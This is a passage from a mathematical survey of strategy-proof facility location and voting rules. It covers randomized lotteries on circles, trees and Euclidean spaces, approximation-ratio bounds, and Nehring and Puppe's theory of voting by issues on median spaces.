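An agent could also lie to trigger the line lottery. Honest reporting gives an expected distance of at most three hours. After such a lie, the agent's distances from the two ends of the reported arc add up to at least six hours, and the arc's midpoint is at least three hours away. The expected distance is then at least 1/4 · 6 + 1/2 · 3 = 3 hours, so the agent gains nothing by lying. Alon and colleagues use a longer calculation to rule out lies that switch from the line lottery to the gap lottery.

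The ratio of 3/2 is the best possible on a circle, because short arcs behave like lines. But groups can manipulate the combined lottery. On a circle of length 100 with peaks at 5, 50 and 75, the agents at 5 and 50 can report 10 and 45, which lowers both agents' expected distance from 24.75 to 24.25.

### Why trees are harder

On a tree with n agents, one strategy-proof lottery picks each agent's reported peak with probability 1/(n + 2) and the location that minimises the greatest distance to any reported peak with probability 2/(n + 2). If an agent misreports its peak by a distance δ, this central location moves by at most δ/2, so the agent's expected gain from that move is at most δ/(n + 2). This never exceeds its expected loss from misreporting its own peak, which is δ/(n + 2). The ratio is at most 2 − 2/(n + 2), which approaches 2 as n grows.

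Alon and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof lottery can do much better on all trees. Their proof starts with half the agents at each end of a road of length 1. The facility's expected distance from one of these ends is at least 1/2. They then divide the agents at that end equally among the far ends of m other roads of length 1 that start there.

A facility at distance s from the junction can be on at most one of the m roads, so it is 1 + s from the agents on all the others. When m is large, the expected distance averaged over the roads is almost 3/2, so at least one group of agents has an expected distance that large. That group then moves along m new roads of length 2, a group at the end of one of those roads moves along roads of length 4, and so on.

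All the agents remain within one newest road's length of the junction where the last move began. For large m, the bounds are:

| Moves | Some group's expected distance | Lowest possible greatest distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 8 | 1.9375 |

On a line or a circle, only two directions lead away from a point. If agents move a distance of 1 from the point, some in each direction, and the facility is 1/2 away from it on one side, the facility is 1/2 from one group and 3/2 from the other, an average of only 1. Trees are harder when many roads meet at a junction, because the facility can be near the agents on only one of those roads. Alon and colleagues suggest that trees with few roads at each junction might allow better lotteries.

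### Two agents in the plane

With two agents in the plane, a lottery can use locations off the line through their peaks. Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, and Nguyễn and colleagues independently found the same rule. It treats the two reports as opposite corners of a square and picks one of the other two corners, each with probability 1/2. For peaks (0, 0) and (2, 0), the facility goes to (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both are √2 from each agent, while the midpoint is 1 from each, so the ratio is √2, or about 1.414, compared with the best possible ratio of 3/2 on the line.

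Nguyễn and colleagues give a short proof that the rule is strategy-proof. Suppose agent 1 reports (0, 0) and agent 2's peak is (1, 0). Whatever agent 2 reports, a quarter turn about (0, 0) takes one possible facility location, v, to the other, w. The same turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the distance from (1, 0) to v equals the distance from (0, 1) to w.

Agent 2's expected distance is then half the length of the path from (1, 0) to w to (0, 1). That path is at least √2 long, so the expected distance is at least √2/2. An honest report gives exactly √2/2.

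The rule is inefficient, since both agents always prefer the midpoint. Keeping the facility away from the midpoint removes the reward for exaggerating. An agent who reports a point farther from the other agent moves the midpoint closer to its own peak, but also enlarges the square.

The ratio of √2 is optimal among lotteries that move, turn and rescale with the reports. Gomes and colleagues show that, with peaks (−1, 0) and (1, 0), it is enough to consider locations at the same distance Z from both agents. If an agent exaggerates slightly outwards, the distance from its true peak to the location changes at the rate Z/2 − 1/Z, which is negative when Z is less than √2. This rate must average zero over the lottery, because otherwise the agent would gain from a small lie outwards or inwards. The average of Z is therefore twice the average of 1/Z. Since the average of 1/Z is at least 1 divided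 by the average of Z, the average of Z is at least √2.

Without the symmetry assumption, the best lower bound for two agents is √5/2, or about 1.118, which Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami obtained in 2024. The argument for the line gives this weaker bound in the plane because a facility at distance s from the midpoint may be displaced perpendicular to the line. Its greatest distance from an agent is then √(1 + s²), not 1 + s.

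### Larger groups in the plane

Larger groups make the plane harder than the line. Gomes and colleagues start with equal numbers of agents at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre. The centre minimises the total distance to the corners, so at least one corner has an expected distance of at least 1 from the facility. They then spread the agents from this corner evenly around the circle of radius √3 centred on it, which passes through the other two corners.

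The facility's expected distance from the circle's centre is still at least 1. Wherever the facility is, some agent is almost directly opposite it, so the greatest distance is the facility's distance from the centre plus nearly √3. If the facility were at the centre, the greatest distance would be √3. The ratio is therefore at least 1 + 1/√3 in the limit, or about 1.577.

This argument needs enough agents to fill the circle. It gives 1.382 for nine agents and 1.506 for 15. A separate argument gives 1.277 for any group of three or more. In d dimensions, a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle, gives the bound

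1 + √(d / (2(d + 1))).

This is 3/2 on the line and about 1.612 in three dimensions, and it approaches 1.707 as d grows.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, raised the bound for the plane to about 1.605 in August. Nguyễn and colleagues independently obtained the same bound in September. Both proofs add a step before the triangle argument. Half the agents start at a point O and half at a point A, which is a distance of 1 from O. If the facility's expected distance from O is at least 1/2, the agents at O move to the other two corners of an equilateral triangle centred at O with a corner at A.

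Because the facility cannot always be at O, the average distance to the corners is now at least

(1/2 + 2√1.75)/3 ≈ 1.049.

At least one corner has an expected distance this large. Spreading that corner's agents around a circle as before gives 1 + 1.049/√3 ≈ 1.605.

### Many dimensions

In spaces with many dimensions, the best ratio approaches 2, as it does on trees. Barak and Talgam-Cohen explain that the tree proof does not carry over directly, because distances on a tree add up along a path, while in Euclidean space a straight line can be shorter. Their proof instead moves the agents in directions perpendicular to all earlier moves.

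If the facility is at distance s from a point and the agents there move a distance of 1 in many new directions, their average distance from the facility becomes almost √(s² + 1). After k such moves, some group has an expected distance of about √k from the facility. By Pythagoras's theorem, that group is also about √k from where the agents started. Every agent is within about √k/2 of the point halfway between the group and the start, so the ratio is close to 2.

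With about √d moves, each using about √d dimensions, this gives a lower bound of 2 − O(1/√d) for large groups. Nguyễn and colleagues use increasingly long moves and finish by spreading agents over a sphere. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, also from August, gives a lower bound whose gap from 2 shrinks exponentially in √d for large enough groups. So no lottery can guarantee a constant ratio below 2 for every number of agents and dimensions.

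### The best known lotteries for large groups

The average-or-random-agent lottery described for the plane has a ratio of 2 − 1/n in every Euclidean space, as Tang and colleagues proved. For four or more agents in the plane, Nguyễn and colleagues do slightly better. They draw a rectangle around the reports with sides parallel to the axes, pick its centre with probability 2/(n + 2), and pick each report with probability 1/(n + 2). The ratio is at most

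2 − (3 − √2)/(n + 2).

For ten agents, this is about 1.868, compared with 1.9.

This lottery is strategy-proof by the same proof as the tree lottery, because moving a report by δ moves the rectangle's centre by at most δ/2. The centre of the smallest circle around the reports would be a better location, but it can move by more than δ/2. For example, if two reports are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), moving a third from (0, 1) to (0, 2) moves the circle's centre from (0, 0) to (0, 3/4).

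For large groups in the plane, the best possible ratio is thus known only to lie between 1.605 and 2.

A planner who also cares about total distance can use the coordinate-wise median. Chan and colleagues show that in the plane its greatest distance is also within a factor of 2 of the optimum. Barak and Talgam-Cohen found that in higher dimensions this ratio can reach 1 + √2. It goes no higher. We can put the centre of the smallest ball around the peaks at the origin and let its radius be 1. In each coordinate, at least half the peaks are at least as far from 0 as the median is. Each peak's squared coordinates add up to at most 1, so the median's add up to at most 2. The median is therefore within √2 of the centre and within 1 + √2 of every agent. Choosing the axes at random lowers the ratio to 2 in any number of dimensions.

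#### Comparing expected distances instead

Barak and Talgam-Cohen also consider a planner who minimises the largest of the agents' expected distances. On the line, picking each of the two outermost reports with probability 1/2 is then optimal, because every agent's expected distance is half the distance between those two reports.

In the plane, a lottery can turn the axes by a random angle and then pick a random corner of the rectangle around the reports. Each corner combines the smallest or largest report in each coordinate, so the rule for any fixed angle and corner is itself strategy-proof. The lottery's ratio is at most 1.598, whereas no strategy-proof lottery can achieve a ratio below 1.605 for the expected greatest distance. The advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows, and the best ratio again approaches 2.

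### Facilities outside the agents' space

A radio antenna can serve people along a road without standing on the road. Gomes and colleagues therefore study agents on a line when the facility may be anywhere in the plane. If the outermost reports are l and r, their deterministic rule builds at

((l + r)/2, (r − l)/2),

which is above the midpoint by half the distance between the ends. Nguyễn and colleagues found the same rule and a short proof that it is strategy-proof. The squared distance from an agent at x to the facility is

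((x − l)² + (x − r)²)/2.

An honest report keeps each end as close to x as the agent can make it, so no lie reduces this distance.

The rule has a ratio of √2 for any number of agents, and Gomes and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategy-proof rule has a lower one. This is lower than even the best ratio for lotteries restricted to locations on the line. The argument that deterministic rules cannot achieve a ratio below 2 fails here because it moves agents' peaks to the facility, which is now off the line. Among lotteries, √2 is known to be optimal only for those whose outcomes shift and rescale with the reports.

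For agents in a plane and a facility in three-dimensional space, the corresponding rule places the facility above the centre of the rectangle around the reports, at a height of half the rectangle's diagonal, and has a ratio of √3. For agents in d dimensions the ratio is √(d + 1), which is no better than a dictatorship's once d reaches 3.

Nguyễn and colleagues give another rule, whose ratio is below 2 in any number of dimensions. It places the facility above the average of the reports, at a height equal to their standard deviation. The squared distance from any point p to the facility is the average of the squared distances from p to the reports. An agent at p controls only its own term in that average, and an honest report makes that term zero. The ratio is 2√((n − 1)/n), which is √2 for two agents and approaches 2 as the number of agents grows.

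Gomes and colleagues also consider agents on a circle of radius 1 and a facility anywhere in the plane, like a wind platform at sea that serves towns around a bay. Distances are now straight-line distances. If the reports do not fit on an arc shorter than half the circle, their lottery builds at the centre, which is optimal. Otherwise, let A and B be the ends of the shortest arc that contains the reports, and let α be the arc's angle. The lottery picks A and B with probability

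cos(α/2) / (2(1 + cos(α/2)))

each, and otherwise the midpoint of the straight line between them. For a very short arc, these probabilities are close to those of the line lottery, and the ratio is close to its maximum of 3/2. For an arc of 120 degrees, A and B each have probability 1/6 and the ratio is 4/3. As the arc approaches half the circle, the lottery almost always picks the midpoint.

This lottery also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. For example, the agents at A and B cannot both gain, because their distances from any location add up to at least the distance between them, and the sum already equals that distance when everyone reports honestly. A deterministic rule that prevents such group gains cannot have a ratio below 2, even though it may place the facility off the circle.

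## Comparing the spaces: what a space must have for a good rule to exist

Each table entry gives the group sizes, of two or more agents, for which a deterministic, strategy-proof and onto rule of that kind exists.

| Space | Preferences | No dictator | Anonymous | Anonymous and efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | distance or all single-peaked | all n | all n | all n |
| Tree | distance or all single-peaked | all n | all n | all n |
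| Circle | distance | none | none | none |
| Circle with branches | distance | all n | none | none |
| Hypercube or grid, two dimensions | all single-peaked | all n | all n | odd n |
| Hypercube or grid, three or more dimensions | all single-peaked | all n | all n | none |
| Hypercube or grid, any dimension | distance, counted in steps | all n | all n | all n |
| Plane | straight-line distance | all n | all n | odd n |
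| Three or more Euclidean dimensions | straight-line distance | all n | all n | none |

*The structure of strategy-proof social choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) presents a single theory that accounts for most of the rows. The presence of cycles does not explain the pattern by itself, because the four corners of a square form a cycle and majority voting works there. The number of dimensions does not explain it either, because the answer for a cube depends on the preferences.

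### Describing a space by yes/no issues

Nehring and Puppe describe a finite set of locations by properties that each location has or lacks. A property and its negation form an issue. On a line of numbered stops, the issues are whether the facility's stop number is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. On a tree, there is one issue for each edge, namely which side of the edge the facility should be on. On an even cycle, each issue is a choice between two halves of the cycle.

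A location y is *between* x and z if it has every property that x and z share. Preferences are single-peaked if an agent always prefers y to z when y is between the agent's peak and z. This definition covers all the finite cases above. It also covers elections with unrestricted rankings, where the properties are "is candidate x" and "is not candidate x". With these properties, no candidate is between two others, so every ranking is single-peaked.

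For these preferences, every strategy-proof onto rule is *voting by issues*, which extends voting by committees beyond the hypercube. Each agent votes for all the properties of its reported peak, and a property is adopted if its supporters form a winning coalition for it. A coalition is winning for a property exactly when the remaining agents are not a winning coalition for its negation.

An agent cannot gain by lying. Suppose an agent with peak p gets x by telling the truth and y by lying. If p and y share a property, that property won when the agent lied. The agent's honest vote supports it, so it also wins when the agent tells the truth. Therefore x has every property that p and y share. This puts x between p and y, so the agent prefers x.

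### The intersection property

Voting by issues can produce a combination of answers that no location satisfies. Nehring and Puppe call a set of properties a *critical family* if no location has all of them, but dropping any one leaves a set that some location has. Their *intersection property* requires that any choice of winning coalitions, one for each property in a critical family, has a common member.

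Suppose we choose one coalition for each property in the family, and no agent belongs to all of them. Let each agent report a location that has every property in the family except one whose coalition excludes that agent. The members of each coalition then all vote for its property, so all the properties win, although no location has them all.

Conversely, if incompatible properties win, some of them form a critical family. An agent who belonged to all of their supporting coalitions would have reported a location with all of those properties, but no such location exists.

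#### A tree

Suppose three roads meet at a stop O. Road A has stops A1 and A2, and the other roads have one stop each, B1 and C1. There are four edges and so four issues.

On a tree, every critical family has exactly two members. Suppose one had three or more. We could then choose three of its properties and, for each one, a stop that has all the others in the family. Every property in the family would belong to at least two of these three stops, and so also to their median, which lies between every two of them. The median would therefore have every property in the family, which is impossible because no stop has all the properties in a critical family.

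The intersection property therefore concerns only pairs of sides that do not overlap. In the anonymous case, let a, b and c be the numbers of votes needed to bring the facility onto roads A, B and C, and a′ the number needed to bring it to A2. The conditions are

a + b ≥ n + 1, a + c ≥ n + 1, b + c ≥ n + 1 and a′ ≥ a.

With three agents, a = b = c = 2 and a′ = 3 satisfy these conditions. If the peaks are A2, A1 and B1, road A gets two votes but A2 gets only one, so the facility goes to A1. If the peaks are A2, B1 and C1, no road gets enough votes, so the facility goes to O. If one vote is enough to bring the facility onto road A, then b and c must both be 3. Schummer and Vohra's consistency condition has the same effect on continuous trees.

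#### A 6-cycle

When a group must build one or two of the projects a, b and c, the possible outcomes form a 6-cycle. Nehring and Puppe show that this cycle has two critical families with three members each, "build a, build b, build c" and "reject a, reject b, reject c".

Suppose coalition S can force the group to build a. All the agents together can force it to build c. By the intersection property, S must share a member with every coalition that can force b. The agents outside S therefore cannot force b, so S can block it. In the same way, the other critical family implies that a coalition that can block b can force c. Repeating these steps gives

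force a → block b → force c → block a → force b → block c → force a.

The same coalitions therefore win on every issue, for yes and for no. The intersection property then requires any three winning coalitions to share a member, which leaves only a dictator, by the argument given for Euclidean space. The same condition causes the failure in three dimensions, but there it is needed to keep the outcome efficient, whereas on the 6-cycle it is needed for an outcome to exist at all.

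Nehring and Puppe prove more generally that a finite space described by properties admits only dictatorships if and only if steps of this kind lead from every property to every other. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a special case. With three candidates, a coalition that can block one candidate can elect either of the others, and a coalition that can elect a candidate can block the rest.

### Median spaces

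The tree argument about critical families used only the fact that any three stops have a median. It therefore applies to every *median space*, a space in which any three points have a point that is between each pair of them. Lines, trees, hypercubes, grids and products of trees are median spaces. The 4-cycle is the only cycle that is a median space.

If an odd number of agents decide every issue by majority, any two winning coalitions share a member. The intersection property requires nothing more in a median space, so majority voting always selects a location there. In any other space, some critical family has at least three members, and majority voting can fail to select a location.

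Nehring and Puppe call a rule *neutral* if the same coalitions win on every issue, whether they vote yes or no. They prove that a neutral, strategy-proof and onto rule without a dictator exists if and only if the space is a median space and there are at least three agents. If the rule must also be anonymous, it must be majority voting with an odd number of agents. Outside median spaces, any anonymous, strategy-proof and onto rule has at least one yes or no answer that needs the votes of more than two thirds of the agents.

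Some spaces that are not median spaces still have anonymous rules. Nehring and Puppe show that an anonymous, strategy-proof, onto rule exists for every number of agents if and only if the space has a *median point*, a location that has a median with any two others. The designer can make this point the status quo and change its answer on an issue only when every agent votes for the change. On a tree, where every point is a median point, this is the target rule.

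For example, if the group choosing among three projects may also build nothing, the outcomes {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} still have no median, so this is not a median space. But "build nothing" is a median point, and the corresponding rule builds only the projects that every agent wants. In rare cases, a space without a median point can have an anonymous rule, but only for an odd number of agents. Nehring and Puppe's simplest example has five dimensions.

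Adding "build nothing" to the 6-cycle thus makes anonymity possible. The six old outcomes still form a cycle, but it no longer contains every shortest route between its members, because one shortest route between {a} and {b} passes through the new outcome. When betweenness comes from a graph, an anonymous rule can exist only if the graph has no odd cycles and no cycle longer than four that contains every shortest route between its members. Nehring and Puppe note that this agrees with Schummer and Vohra's result for continuous networks, where every cycle has infinitely many points.

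### Why efficiency stops at two dimensions

Two issues are *independent* if all four combinations of answers are possible. Nehring and Puppe, in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, define the dimension of a space as the size of the largest set of issues in which every two are independent. A tree has dimension 1 however many branches it has, because no two of its edges allow all four combinations. A median space has dimension at most k exactly when it fits inside a product of k trees.

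Efficiency requires that the same coalitions win on any two independent issues. Suppose a coalition S can force a yes on the first issue but not on the second. The other agents, T, can then force a no on the second. If S wants yes on both issues and T wants no on both, the outcome is yes on the first and no on the second. With single-peaked preferences, everybody may prefer no on the first and yes on the second, in which case the outcome is inefficient.

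The theorem says that a strategy-proof onto rule is efficient if and only if it meets this requirement and one of two further conditions holds:

- The space is a median space of dimension at most two.
- The rule is *almost dictatorial*, meaning that one agent can force either answer on at least one issue and at least one of the two answers on every issue.

Schummer and Vohra's special agent on a ring with side roads has this kind of power.

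On a two-dimensional grid, any move away from the majority outcome goes in at most two directions. For each direction, a majority of agents have peaks no farther that way than the outcome. As in the plane, some agent belongs to both majorities. The outcome is between that agent's peak and the new location, so the agent opposes the move. In three dimensions, a move can go in three directions, and the three majorities may have no agent in common.

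The same argument applies in the plane when some agents care more about one coordinate than the other, as Border and Jordan assumed. They claimed that only dictatorships are efficient and strategy-proof for such preferences in two or more dimensions. Nehring and Puppe point out that this is true only in three or more dimensions, and that the published proof for the plane works only for two agents.

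The inefficiency in three dimensions may be rare. When three agents vote on three issues, majority voting is inefficient only if their peaks are the three neighbours of the outcome and all three agents prefer the corner opposite the outcome to the outcome itself. If all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, the peaks have this pattern with probability 3/32, and each agent then prefers the opposite corner with probability 1/12. The overall probability is 3/32 · (1/12)³, or 1 in 18,432, the figure Nehring and Puppe report.

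The theorem also shows that an obstacle's position in a street grid can determine which rules are efficient and strategy-proof. If a pond covers a corner of a three-by-three grid of junctions, the other eight junctions still form a two-dimensional median space, and majority voting with an odd number of agents is efficient and strategy-proof. If the pond covers the middle junction instead, the other eight form a cycle, and the only efficient and strategy-proof rules are dictatorships.

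### Where distance preferences escape the theory

The theory assumes a class of preferences rich enough that, whenever y is not between p and z, some possible agent with peak p prefers z to y. On a line with stops from 0 to 9, for example, the class must include an agent whose peak is 3 and who prefers 9 to 2. Distance preferences exclude this agent because 2 is closer to 3 than 9 is.

Voting by issues remains strategy-proof for distance preferences, provided that any location between an agent's peak and another location is closer to the peak than that other location is. But the theory's impossibility results do not carry over to this narrower class of preferences. If they did, there would be no efficient anonymous rules on a cube and no anonymous rules on a 12-cycle, but both exist under distance preferences.

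The plane is another exception. If "between" means on the straight line between two points, the corners of a triangle have no median. Yet the coordinate-wise median works for an odd number of agents, because straight-line distance also makes preferences single-peaked when "between" means inside the box that two points span. If agents could have any preferences that improve along straight lines towards the peak, these would include preferences whose indifference curves are tilted ellipses, and only dictatorships would remain. The Euclidean rows of the table therefore depend on separate proofs, such as those by Kim and Roush and by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken.

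Some graphs cannot be described by yes/no properties. Suppose two junctions are joined by three equally long routes, with stops x, y and z at their midpoints. Both junctions are between x and z, so they would have every property that x and z share. Since y is between the junctions, it would have these properties too, which would put it between x and z. But y is not on any shortest route from x to z.

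For the same set of outcomes, a good rule may exist for some kinds of preferences but not for others. Suppose three council members divide 10 units of money between department 1, department 2 and a reserve. The rule takes the median proposal for each department and leaves the rest in reserve. The members' ideal divisions, with the reserve last, are (3, 3, 4), (4, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 2), so the outcome is (4, 3, 3).

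Nehring and Puppe show that if each unit in reserve is worth the same and the departments have diminishing returns, the outcomes form a median space and nobody can gain by lying. If the reserve has diminishing returns too, the first member may care most about keeping it at 4. Suppose this member wants to minimize the sum of the squared errors, with the squared error in the reserve counted three times. The honest outcome gives a sum of 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. Reporting (4, 2, 4) makes that the outcome and lowers the sum to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. When all additive preferences with diminishing returns are possible, every strategy-proof onto rule is a dictatorship.

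### From a good rule back to a tree

So far, the shape of the space has determined which rules exist. In 2013, Chatterji, Sanver and Sen worked in the opposite direction, as Chatterji and Zeng report. They started with a class of possible rankings and no given space. For a family of rich classes, they proved that if a class admits an anonymous strategy-proof rule that uses only the peaks, its rankings must be *semi-single-peaked* on some tree.

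Such a tree has a fixed location called the threshold. Each agent's ranking declines along the path from its peak to the threshold, and any location off this path ranks below the point where its branch leaves the path. The rankings are otherwise unrestricted. An anonymous strategy-proof rule for these rankings chooses the point nearest the threshold in the smallest subtree containing all the peaks, which is the threshold itself if it lies in that subtree. The threshold therefore plays the same role as the status quo in Nehring and Puppe's rules.

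Chatterji and Zeng classify the classes of rankings that satisfy three assumptions and admit a rule without a dictator. In each such class, either the rankings are semi-single-peaked, or every two-agent strategy-proof rule that uses only the peaks has a dictator over some middle stretch. They also find that a class admits a unanimous, strategy-proof rule without a dictator exactly when it has the *unique seconds property*, meaning that for some location a, everyone whose peak is a ranks the same location b second. Single-peaked preferences have this property when the space has a dead end, since everyone who wants the last stop on a road ranks the stop before it second.

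The assumptions limit the kinds of spaces that can appear in the result, but they do not by themselves imply a tree, because the class of all possible rankings also satisfies them.

One of these assumptions, also used in the 2013 paper, is that chains of swaps link all the locations. Two locations are linked if there are two possible rankings that differ only by swapping these locations in the top two places. Separable preferences on a square violate this assumption. The ranking (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) is possible, but if we swap the first two locations, an agent with its peak at (1,0) would rank (0,1) above (1,1), which is not separable. The assumption therefore excludes hypercubes, where majority voting is both anonymous and strategy-proof. It also excludes single-peaked preferences on even cycles with four or more vertices. The vertex opposite the peak always comes last on these cycles,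 and swapping the top two vertices changes the peak, so a different vertex would have to come last.

Chatterji and Zeng also require that two of the possible rankings be exact opposites. Single-peaked preferences on a line meet this requirement, but those on a tree with a junction do not. If two agents have their peaks at different dead ends, a third branch leaves the path between those peaks at some junction, and both agents prefer that junction to every stop on the branch, so their rankings are not opposites. Chatterji and Zeng's remaining assumption is a technical condition on dead ends.

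The reverse theorems therefore show that, among rankings that are already one-dimensional in this sense, good rules need a tree-like structure. This is consistent with the results for grids and the plane, which have good rules without being trees.

### When agents can tell only small lies

An agent may be unable to submit a ranking very different from its true one. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2026) studies rules that only have to prevent the smallest lies, in which an agent swaps two neighbouring entries in its ranking. This requirement is weaker than strategy-proofness, so more rules might satisfy it.

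They find two requirements that the rankings must meet for every unanimous rule of this kind to be a dictatorship. First, single swaps must connect all the possible rankings. Second, from any ranking, it must be possible to bring at least two different locations to the top, each through swaps that keep the original top location in place, followed by one more swap.

If we draw an edge between two locations whenever such a swap exchanges them at the top, every location has at least two neighbours, so the graph contains a cycle. The condition is also sufficient if all the unanimous rules that prevent these small lies depend only on the peaks. It is not known whether the condition guarantees this, but Panda and colleagues prove that it leaves only dictatorships under full strategy-proofness.

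For example, suppose four locations lie on a line. Some agents have single-peaked preferences, and others have a least-preferred location and like locations more the farther they are from it on either side. Single-peaked preferences create the edges between neighbours on the line. Preferences of the second kind can rank the two ends first and second in either order, which adds an edge between the ends and closes the cycle. Every unanimous rule that prevents small lies is then a dictatorship. With single-peaked preferences alone, each end of the line has only one neighbour, and median rules are available.

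The requirement that swaps connect the rankings matters here too. Suppose four locations lie on a circle, and each agent ranks them in order round the circle from its peak, in either direction. Full strategy-proofness allows only dictatorships. But no two of these rankings differ by a single swap, so the local test has no misreports to check, and every rule passes it, including anonymous ones.
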